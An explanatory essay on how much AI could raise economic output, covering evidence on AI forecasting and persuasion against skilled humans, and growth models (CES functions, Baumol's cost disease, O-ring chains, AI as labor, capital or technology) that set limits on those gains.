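Smith himself had raised the possibility of a ceiling a year earlier, suggesting that AI might surpass Terence Tao at mathematics but never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

Smith thinks the most obvious advantage of AI is replication. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a society can reinvest its output in data centers for as long as it likes. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. He also thinks AI has an advantage in handling data. The German company Zeiss makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines, and Smith says nobody knows exactly how, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. The AI in his refinery would collect and test such tricks.

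He also suggests that some parts of nature follow what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. Human language seems to be an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it without finding them, but language models still learned to write fluently. If plasma or economies behave this way, AI could learn to control them without reducing them to simple rules.

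Replication brings more tasks up to the ceiling without moving it. If cloud laws exist, people were never close to the ceiling in those fields, and even large groups couldn't reach it, because they have to compress what they know into words. Smith says cloud laws would make Chollet wrong, but he offers them only as a possibility, with language as the main evidence.

Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Chollet counts memory and speed as separate from it, and Smith agrees that the gains he describes don't need more "raw intelligence". Estimating the return to AI doesn't require settling this, because a task ceiling allows for minds with any amount of memory.

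Forecasting already shows that replicating human performance can be valuable even without greater accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting events) can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

### Testing the forecasting prediction

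Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, projected in February that AI models would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls this a great test case. If AI levels off once it matches the best human forecasters, the human level may be close to the ceiling in other skills too. If it keeps improving, we should expect AI to keep improving beyond the human level in those skills as well.

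FutureEval's most careful comparison is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots, answering the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each season the two teams competed. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
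|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score uses logarithms of probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of a percent lower. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), and so could the improvement since spring. Professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of individual professionals and bots.

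AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, one skilled forecaster compares such results to exhibition matches.

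A third comparison, ForecastBench, is more contested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used them to estimate how well superforecasters would do now. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, even though teams reliably beat individuals.

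ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price on some questions, so a system can score well by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price by August, after correcting for the number of tests. Markets could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy. But one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, so at least some prices there were wrong. His return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the many traders who lost money get less attention.

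So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because matching humans is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them. It also fits an AI that has reached the human level and is still improving. The comparisons aren't quite the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind either, since many of the questions are about company results or prices rather than geopolitics. Telling the Future, whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the bots are not close to their ceiling, because some of their flaws, such as being unable to read certain web pages, look easy to fix.

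Short-term questions may also be the easiest kind. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes AI as equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions by November 2026. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that AI was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Forecasts over decades remain largely untested.

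### Testing the persuasion prediction

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured how much more opinions moved after these discussions than after a chat about a non-political subject.

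| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance for pay, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their score was higher with coaching, but the difference could be due to chance.

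The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The debaters were perhaps nearly as persuasive as anyone can be at typing speed, but text can be much more persuasive without that limit.

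In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The persuader was an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These results contradict the broad idea that skilled people already persuade about as well as anyone could. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away a few pence costs the donor money, but most people who give to a children's charity would not say they acted against their interests. A fair test would need a larger sacrifice that people don't endorse afterwards, and researchers could hardly run one ethically.

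The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation was also undetectable four and a half months after the first. A critic in *AI is not normal technology* expects the evidence to refute both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. By the end of 2026, the evidence had not refuted either prediction as they worded it, though the persuasion results make their reasoning about human limits look weaker.

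### Estimating a ceiling

To estimate the limit on how well a task can be done, one can look at how much the best people differ, how much pooling them improves the result, and how noisy the outcome is. All three give useful evidence, but any of them can mislead.

If experts with different training and methods all perform about equally well, something they share is holding them back, and it may be the limit of the task itself. The persuasion experiments show how this inference can go wrong. Persuaders of the same class typically differed in true skill by only an estimated 0.7 points, and the highest estimate for any individual was 9.9. These results suggested a ceiling near ten points, but the AI reached about 13. The people were all limited by how fast they could think and type.

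Small samples mislead too. In the spring 2026 tournament, the average scores of Metaculus's ten professionals ranged from 18.6 to 25.3, but each score was uncertain by at least six points either way, so luck could explain most of the differences.

Pooling works because averaging several forecasts cancels the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose single analysts have an average squared error of 0.20, and the averaged forecasts of pairs have 0.18. If the analysts' individual errors are independent and equally large, pairing halves their contribution to the squared error, so that contribution is 0.04 for a single analyst and the remaining 0.16 is common to everyone. Averaging a very large panel would bring the error close to 0.16, which is an upper limit on the irreducible error because it includes mistakes that everybody makes. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have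 underestimated AI progress every year, and averaging their forecasts would not have helped.

Pooling more bots can also stop helping because the added bots are weaker, not because performance has reached the ceiling. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Looking only at the full team would wrongly suggest that pooling is harmful.

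An estimator can measure the noise in an outcome by collecting all the events that forecasters gave a 30% chance and counting how many happened, but this method can overstate the noise. If 30% happened, the forecasts were well calibrated and their average squared error was 0.21. A better forecaster might divide the same events into 60% that each had a 10% chance and 40% that each had a 60% chance. The overall rate is still 30%, but the average squared error falls to 0.15, so at least 0.06 of the original error came from ignorance rather than chance.

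All of this evidence comes from performances already achieved, so it shows that the ceiling is at least that high. An upper limit has to come from theory, as it does for weather, or from the fact that no score can be better than perfect. In the analysts' case, better thinking could cut the error from 0.20 to 0.16 or lower, and the estimator has to judge how much of the remaining 0.16 is chance. New AI systems can narrow the range of possible ceilings. If systems built in different ways and given different data all level off at the same score, that score is more likely to be the ceiling.

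## Calculating the limit that other inputs set

A task ceiling applies to one task, but almost everything people want takes many. A new drug needs chemistry, animal tests, clinical trials and a factory. Even if AI did all the thinking as well as any mind could, the drug would still have to wait for the trials and the factory. A short formula calculates how much the whole gains when one part of the work becomes perfect, using that part's cost share and σ.

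### Output from many tasks

Economists usually describe the combination with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the quantities of each task, and let α₁, α₂ and so on be weights for their importance. Total output is then

Y = (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

"Constant elasticity" means that σ stays the same however much of each task there is.

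When σ is below 1, r is negative, and a number raised to a negative power shrinks as the number grows. At σ = 0.5, for example, r is −1, so with two equally important tasks

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If Y₁ grows without limit while Y₂ stays at 1, the Y₁ term shrinks to zero and output approaches 2. If Y₁ falls toward zero, its term grows without limit and output falls toward zero however large Y₂ is, so each task is essential. This is the same formula as the one for sorties at σ = 0.5, with planes and pilots as the two tasks.

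In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, tasks are complements to each other, but within a task a machine can replace a person completely. Automation means switching from one to the other. AI could therefore be a perfect substitute for a translator while translation remained a complement to everything else a publisher needs. The list of tasks never changes, so inventions count as new ways to do old tasks. For example, tilling soil is the same task whether people do it by hand, with an ox and a plow, or with a tractor guided by GPS.

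Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example of how complementary tasks limit the gains from a fast-improving technology. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

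### The gain from unlimited output on some tasks

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the others unchanged. Let A be the combined output of the automated tasks and B the combined output of the rest, with weights a and b:

Y^r = a·A^r + b·B^r

In a competitive market, each group's cost share equals its term divided by the total. If s is the cost share of the automated tasks, then

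1 − s = b·B^r ÷ Y^r

Now let A become infinite. Because r is negative, the term with A disappears, and the new output Y′ satisfies

Y′^r = b·B^r = (1 − s)·Y^r

Solving for the ratio of new output to old gives

Y′ ÷ Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Nobody can observe the weights a and b, but they have dropped out, leaving only s and σ.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work. For cognitive work, they suppose that AI automates half of labor's share of GDP, which is about two thirds, so s = 1/3. The table shows GDP as a multiple of its present level.

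| σ | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (s = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise it by 19%, about as much as nine years of ordinary growth at 2% a year. When the cost share s is small, the gain is roughly s × σ ÷ (1 − σ), which equals s at σ = 0.5 and 3s at σ = 0.75.

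The cognitive-work column is much more sensitive to σ than the software column. As σ increases from 0.3 to 0.75, the gain from unlimited cognitive work rises from 19% to nearly 240%. Two people could therefore agree on the cost share and the formula but expect very different gains from AI solely because they disagree about σ.

### What the freed workers do next

The derivation kept B, the output of the remaining tasks, at its old level. Jones and Tonetti say so in passing, with the words "assuming no other changes". But the people and equipment that used to do the automated tasks now have nothing to do. If all of them move to the remaining tasks and work there as productively as those already doing them, the remaining tasks have 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many inputs. B rises by that factor, and so does total output:

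Y′ ÷ Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The same exponent appears in Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation, where a given workforce concentrates on a shrinking list of tasks.

The two results differ because an air force that no longer pays its pilots can buy more planes. At σ = 0.5, unlimited pilots raise the daily sorties of ten planes from 10 to 20. If the pilots are also free, the air force can spend their old wages, half of its budget, on ten more planes. Twenty planes flying twice a day make 40 sorties, four times the original number.

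For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, moving everyone into the remaining jobs raises output from 1.19 to 1.78 times present GDP. At σ = 0.5 it rises from 1.5 to 2.25 times, and at σ = 0.75 from 3.4 to 5.1 times. At σ = 0.3, unlimited thinking multiplies output by 1.19, and having 50% more people in the remaining jobs multiplies it by a further 1.5. When σ is low, most of the benefit of unlimited intelligence therefore comes from moving people into the remaining jobs.

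The gap between the two cases widens as AI automates more tasks. If AI took over tasks that account for 95% of spending, then at σ = 0.3 output would be 3.6 times as high if none of the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks, and 72 times as high if all of them did. The actual increase should lie somewhere between, because a programmer may take a long time to become an electrician and may not be a very good one, and an office computer can't replace a nurse. If half the freed inputs moved and worked as well as those already there, unlimited cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would multiply output by 1.19 × 1.25, or about 1.49.

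Other things could also raise the output of the remaining tasks. Coey points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have the strongest incentive to work on whatever is holding output back. He also suggests counting AI agents as an additional kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, and allowing for bottleneck tasks that people and machines do together, so that better machines make those people more productive. With these suggestions, Coey accepts the algebra but disputes how fast B can grow, which matters a great deal because doubling B doubles total output once the automated tasks are unlimited. He concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building the models.

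### Baumol's cost disease

The formula uses today's cost share, which changes as AI improves. In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained this kind of change, now called Baumol's cost disease. Factory workers produce more each year, so their wages rise. Schools have to raise teachers' pay too, or teachers will leave for the factories, but each teacher still teaches about as many pupils as before. Lessons therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. When σ is below 1, people don't cut back on lessons enough to offset the higher price, so schools take a growing share of spending.

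Suppose half of all spending goes to goods, whose productivity grows 10% a year, and half to services, whose productivity grows 1% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. The economy at first grows by the average, 5.5% a year. After a little over fifty years, the price of goods relative to services has fallen to a hundredth of its starting level, and the share of spending that goes to goods has fallen to 9%. Growth has therefore fallen to 1.8% a year, although neither sector has slowed.

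*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation that has included textile looms, steam engines and computers, and concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In its model, automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while adding machines to tasks already automated lowers it. If the two effects balance, the share stays constant and the economy can grow steadily while automation continues. According to BBVA OpenMind, this offers an alternative to an earlier theory, in which the share stays constant only because new tasks for people keep arriving.

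The limit has a simple form if all tasks are equally important and people are equally good at each. When machines do a fraction β of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people divide their time among the rest, output per person is

(1 ÷ (1 − β))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times what it would be without machines. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 4 times when machines do half the tasks, 100 times when they do 90%, and 10,000 times when they do 99%. At any one time, better machines on the tasks already automated can only bring output closer to the present limit. Raising the limit takes either more automated tasks or people who get better at the remaining ones.

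Jones and Tonetti describe three long-run cases. If 5% of tasks always need people, perhaps teaching kindergarten or caring for patients with dementia, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If machines eventually do every task, they can also make more machines, and growth explodes. If people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, either outcome is possible.

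Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their machines improved at the historical rate, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact figure depends heavily on σ, which they set at 0.3. It drops to 57% at σ = 0.1, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, which is more than all the growth that occurred. It also depends on ChatGPT's judgments about which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. In all three estimates, most of the growth came from machines taking on new tasks.

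### Chains that fail at one step

The CES function combines quantities, but for some products the quality of each step matters more. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, mentions a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on such cases in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If a product needs n steps, and q is the chance that a step succeeds, then

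chance that the product works = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

For ten steps, this gives:

| Quality of the steps | Chance that the product works |
|---|---|
| All ten at 80% | 11% |
| All ten at 95% | 60% |
| One perfect, nine at 95% | 63% |
| All ten at 99% | 90% |
| Nine perfect, one at 95% | 95% |

Raising quality at every step of the chain has increasing returns. Going from 80% to 95% adds 49 points to the chance of success, about three for each point of quality, and going from 95% to 99% adds another 30, more than seven for each point. An AI that does every step at 80% is nearly useless for the whole job, but one that is only somewhat better at each step is valuable, so the usefulness of AI can jump even when its skill improves smoothly.

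The steps that don't improve limit the quality of the whole chain. If AI does five of the steps perfectly and people do each of the other five correctly 95% of the time, the product works 77% of the time, and improving the AI further doesn't raise that rate.

Multiplying the steps of an O-ring chain corresponds to σ = 1 in the CES formula, where one unlimited input is enough for unlimited output. The chain has a limit only because nobody can do a step better than perfectly, which amounts to a task ceiling on each step. Checking the work can loosen the limit. If somebody can tell at once that a step has failed and try it again, a step that works 95% of the time succeeds within two attempts 99.75% of the time, and the chain of ten works 98% of the time. Poor steps do the most damage when the error stays hidden until the end.

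*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker's time is limited, so when a machine takes over some steps, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker spends an hour on each of ten steps, with a 5% chance of failing at each, and the failure rate halves whenever the time per step doubles. If the product works only when every step succeeds, it works 60% of the time. If a machine that succeeds 93% of the time, less often than the worker, takes over one step, the worker has about 67 minutes for each of the other nine, and the product works 61% of the time. Someone who compared the worker and the machine only at that step would have rejected the machine.

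Freed inputs also move within one person's working day, when automating one task leaves more time for the others. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to automate several tasks together before automation is profitable, even if the machines improve gradually. Workers can earn more under partial automation because their remaining tasks now determine the quality of a more valuable product. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that when tasks are complements, common indexes of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task in a job, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

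*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs in which AI does several adjacent steps in a row. This reduces handoffs between people and machines, so whether a person or AI should do a step depends on who does the steps next to it. In this model, too, improvements in AI quality have non-linear effects on productivity. Both models are theoretical, and the size of these effects in real jobs remains to be measured.

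### An economy of thinking and physical work

*Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025), by the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu, uses a CES function to combine its physical and intelligence sectors. The intelligence sector includes everything that people could do remotely, and the physical sector includes everything that needs a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Total output is

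Y = (τP^r + (1 − τ)I^r)^(1/r)

where P is physical output, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight on the physical sector. Each sector combines labor with its own kind of capital, and workers move to whichever pays better.

| Parameter | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| σ between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 | Estimates for capital and labor in American manufacturing |
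| σ between AI and people at intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for similar goods |
| Returns to scale in the intelligence sector | 0.94 | Professional services |
| Workers in the physical sector at the start | 30% | Workers whose jobs require using their feet or legs |
| Weight on the physical sector (τ) | 0.2 | Chosen for illustration |
| Weight on capital within the physical sector | 0.7 | Chosen for illustration |

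Suppose AI already does every intelligence task, and the physical sector has a fixed number of workers and machines. With the baseline values, the first doubling of AI raises total output by 37%, and the tenth raises it by only about 1%. Unlimited AI would raise output to about 3.2 times its initial level. Intelligence receives 54% of income at the start, so the cap formula gives the same limit, (1 ÷ 0.46)^1.5 ≈ 3.2.

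Körding and Marinescu's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates the limit on a single task with a baseball batter. A smarter brain would predict the ball's path better, but some balls would still be out of reach.

In the model, workers move to physical tasks as AI takes over intelligence tasks. Abundant intelligence makes physical work more productive, which raises wages, but more workers share the same tools and buildings, which lowers them. In the baseline, wages rise at first and later fall. In a version where AI doubles every six months and takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rise throughout and then level off. In another, where AI doubles every two years and σ between the sectors is 1.33, wages fall during automation and then grow without limit. Easier substitution between virtual and physical services gives more output in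 the long run but can lower wages during automation.

The saturation follows from a σ below 1, but the rise and fall of wages depends on less well-supported assumptions. Körding and Marinescu chose the two weights to illustrate a wage path of that shape, and when they raised τ from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rose throughout. They say the rise and fall isn't a prediction. They also borrowed the σ of 0.6, reasoning that capital resembles physical work and labor resembles thinking.

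Their evidence that intelligence saturates also has other possible explanations. They cite research finding that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, and a late-2024 survey in which people who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Slow adoption or the limited ability of 2024's chatbots would produce the same numbers. They also cite a finding that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them. Because that finding is about differences in quality between people and their model is about the quantity of AI, it is of little use for estimating the return they want.

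A reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that intelligence can design robots and the factories that make them, so physical output need not stay scarce. Their paper notes that industrial robots fell in price from over $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years, with the decline slowing, while the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. That record supports their view for the near future. But human engineers designed those robots, so it can't show how fast the price would fall with far more and better engineering. The disagreement is about how fast P can grow, as Coey's was about B.

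### A small cost share and a large contribution

An input with a small cost share can still be important, and the usual mistake with these formulas is to conclude otherwise. The Los Alamos laboratory designed the first atomic bombs, yet Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its cost at $74 million out of the project's $1,890 million, or about 4%. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian of science Alex Wellerstein, reports that some 80% of the money went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. In The Korea Times, Mukunda uses these figures to argue that intelligence alone doesn't produce power over the world.

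The figures support that argument. If we model the project as a CES function with σ = 0.5, unlimited design work would have raised its output by only 4%. But under the same function, reducing design work has a very different effect.

| Design work, compared with what Los Alamos did | Output of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One hundredth | 20% |
| One tenth | 74% |
| The same | 100% |
| Ten times | 104% |
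| Unlimited | 104% |

An input's cost share measures only the gain from adding a little more of it. When σ is below 1, an essential input can have a small share because it is already plentiful. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

The laboratory's 4% also understates the project's cognitive work. The project spent nearly as much on research and development elsewhere, and engineers had to design the plants. To apply the formula to cognitive work, an estimator has to work out how much of each budget line, including those for construction, paid for thinking.

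Thinking can also make the expensive inputs more productive. Wellerstein recounts that after the first nuclear test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium in the bomb intended for Hiroshima into several bombs of the more efficient implosion type. General Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible. Oak Ridge, the site that produced the uranium, had cost $1.2 billion, and a better use of its output would have been worth far more than 4%. The cap formula leaves out this gain because it assumes that better thinking improves only the cognitive tasks and that each kilogram of uranium stays as productive as before.

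## Deciding whether AI counts as labor, capital or technology

The formula for the limit set by other inputs needs a cost share, and the right share depends on where AI enters the production function. According to Jones and Tonetti, labor received an average of 65% of American private business income between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35%. Treating AI as extra workers means using labor's share, while treating it as extra machines means using capital's. Treating it as technology requires a different formula, because a new idea can raise the productivity of every worker and machine at once. Economists have built growth models that treat AI in each of these three ways.

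### AI as labor

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add AI systems to the human workforce. If H is the number of human workers, N the number of AI workers and K the amount of capital, output is

Y = A × (H + N)^α × K^(1 − α)

Here A is the level of technology and α is labor's cost share, set here at 0.7. This is the CES function at σ = 1, where the cost shares become exponents. Adding H to N assumes that an AI worker can do any job a person can.

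The human workforce grows only as fast as the population, but a society can buy AI workers:

new AI workers per year = savings spent on AI ÷ cost of one AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost at about $15,000 for computing and electricity. They divide a rough estimate of the operations a human brain performs each second, 10^15, by the number a dollar's worth of hardware could perform in 2023. The figure assumes AI software as efficient as the brain, so the true cost could be much higher or lower.

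Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model a gradual transition to a similar economy. They rank human tasks by how complex they are to automate, and machines become able to do the more complex ones over time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes their scenarios, including one in which machines can do every task within 20 years and a more aggressive one in which they can within five. After that, computing substitutes perfectly for labor. Wages can fall earlier, because once machines can do enough of the tasks, an additional worker adds no more to output than an additional machine, even though people still do some of the work.

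"AI as labor" describes what AI can do, but the supply of AI workers grows as capital does, because somebody has to buy the hardware for each one, just as a factory buys a lathe.

### AI as capital

Task models treat AI as machines that take over one task after another. Joseph Zeira started this line of work in 1998. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended it in 2018 by letting new tasks for people appear as machines take over old ones, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI. In Jones and Tonetti's version, the output of task i is

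Yᵢ = mᵢ × Kᵢ + hᵢ × Lᵢ

where m is what a unit of capital produces at that task and h is what a unit of labor produces. The firm uses a machine when rent ÷ m is no more than wage ÷ h, and then combines the tasks through a CES function with σ below 1.

Suppose a lawyer earns $40 an hour and reviews four contracts an hour, so each review costs $10. If a machine's reviews cost $12, the firm keeps the lawyer. It switches when the machine's cost falls to $10, but saves money only as that cost falls further, to $5 and then $1. Jones and Tonetti prove more generally that when automation is gradual, switching a task to machines adds nothing to productivity by itself. The gain comes afterward, because the task then improves as fast as machines do, which in their data is at least three percentage points a year faster than people.

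This helps with an old puzzle about computers. Economists often write output as

Y = F(capital × capital's productivity, labor × labor's productivity)

and then have to decide which productivity a better computer raises. It might be like owning two old computers, or it might be like giving the user more hours in the day. Much of the literature chose the first and used the falling price of information technology to measure how fast capital was improving. Jones and Tonetti answer at the level of the task. A better computer raises m for the tasks that computers already do. It does nothing for a worker's skill at the tasks people still do, although it can raise that worker's wage because the two kinds of task are complements.

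Productivity across the whole economy can look quite different from productivity within tasks. From 1950 to 2023, the measured productivity of capital in American business fell by 1.0% a year while that of labor rose by 2.3%, even though machines were improving much faster than people. Automation explains both figures because it spreads capital over more tasks, which makes each unit look less productive, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes them look more productive.

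Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, concentrating the same workers on 19% of tasks instead of 67% would raise labor's measured productivity about sixfold, or 2.5% a year, which is slightly more than the recorded increase. If AI takes over tasks in the same way, growth statistics will show this as an improvement in labor, even if no worker has become more skilled.

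### AI as technology

The remaining option is to let AI speed up the discovery of ideas, which then raise productivity everywhere. Models of this kind follow work by Paul Romer and Charles Jones in the 1990s and rest on an idea production function:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is now the stock of ideas, R is the research input and ν is a constant. The parallelization exponent λ measures the gain from doing more research at once, as it did for copies. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. (This β is unrelated to the one in the previous section, which was the share of tasks that machines do.) Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and β = 3, so doubling the research input doubles the growth rate, and doubling the stock of ideas cuts it to an eighth.

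If research rises tenfold and stays ten times above its old path, growth at first rises tenfold too. As ideas accumulate, growth slows, and it returns to its old rate once A^β has also risen tenfold. The stock of ideas is then larger by a factor of

10^(λ ÷ β) = 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2

If the stock of ideas had been growing at 1% a year, it would be about 1.5 times its old path after ten years and 2.0 times after fifty. More research therefore raises the level of knowledge permanently but its growth rate only temporarily.

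The ratio λ ÷ β matters more than either exponent. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, Jones and Tonetti use one third, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.35. Their agreement is weak evidence because all three rely on the same 2020 study of falling research productivity by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb.

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from a research institute at Anthropic, tie research spending to GDP, so AI adds to research only by raising GDP. In their extreme scenario, GDP and research are both about 32% higher in 2030 than they would be without AI. Even if that lasted, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10% higher, and most of the gain would come decades later. They call their estimate a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways automation and research can speed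 each other up.

Coey has a more basic objection to equations like this one. They have a single stock of ideas, so they treat a better way to train a model the same as a better fertilizer and give no special role to AI that improves AI. He suggests tracking several stocks of ideas that affect output differently. He also doubts that the exponents would stay the same once AI does much of the research, since economists estimated them from decades when people did the research.

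### A tenfold rise in each

Suppose the labor share is 0.65 and the chosen input rises tenfold while the others stay fixed. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, ten times the labor multiplies output by 10^0.65, and ten times the capital multiplies it by 10^0.35. The figures for σ = 0.3 come from the CES function.

| What rises tenfold | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
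| Labor | 4.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Capital | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Research, after the full effect on ideas | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

At σ = 0.3, ten times as much labor raises output almost as much as unlimited labor would, because the fixed capital limits output. The research row is the same in both columns because ideas multiply the output of labor and capital together, so neither runs short. Labor gives the largest gain when σ is 1, but research does when σ is 0.3, though only after a long wait.

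The labor row multiplies the whole workforce by ten, not just the number of AI workers. The American workforce is about 165 million, so a tenfold rise would need nearly 1.5 billion AI workers. At $15,000 each, they would cost about $22 trillion, almost a third of the American capital stock, which Erdil and Besiroglu value at $70 trillion. If there were only a million AI workers today, a tenfold increase in their number would enlarge the workforce by about 5% and raise output by 3.5% at σ = 1.

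### When capital accumulates

Over time, a richer society saves more and builds more machines. If it saves a constant fraction of its output, capital grows until the ratio of capital to output returns to its earlier level. Allowing for this growth in capital changes the results a great deal.

| What rises tenfold | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 10 times | 10 times |
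| Number of machines, once | No change | No change |
| Productivity of each machine | 3.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Research | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

If the number of workers grows tenfold, the number of machines eventually does too, and with ten times as much of both, output also grows tenfold. The value of σ affects how hard the transition is, but not the final level of output. A one-time tenfold increase in machines has no lasting effect, because savings are too small to replace them all as they wear out, and the stock shrinks back to its old level.

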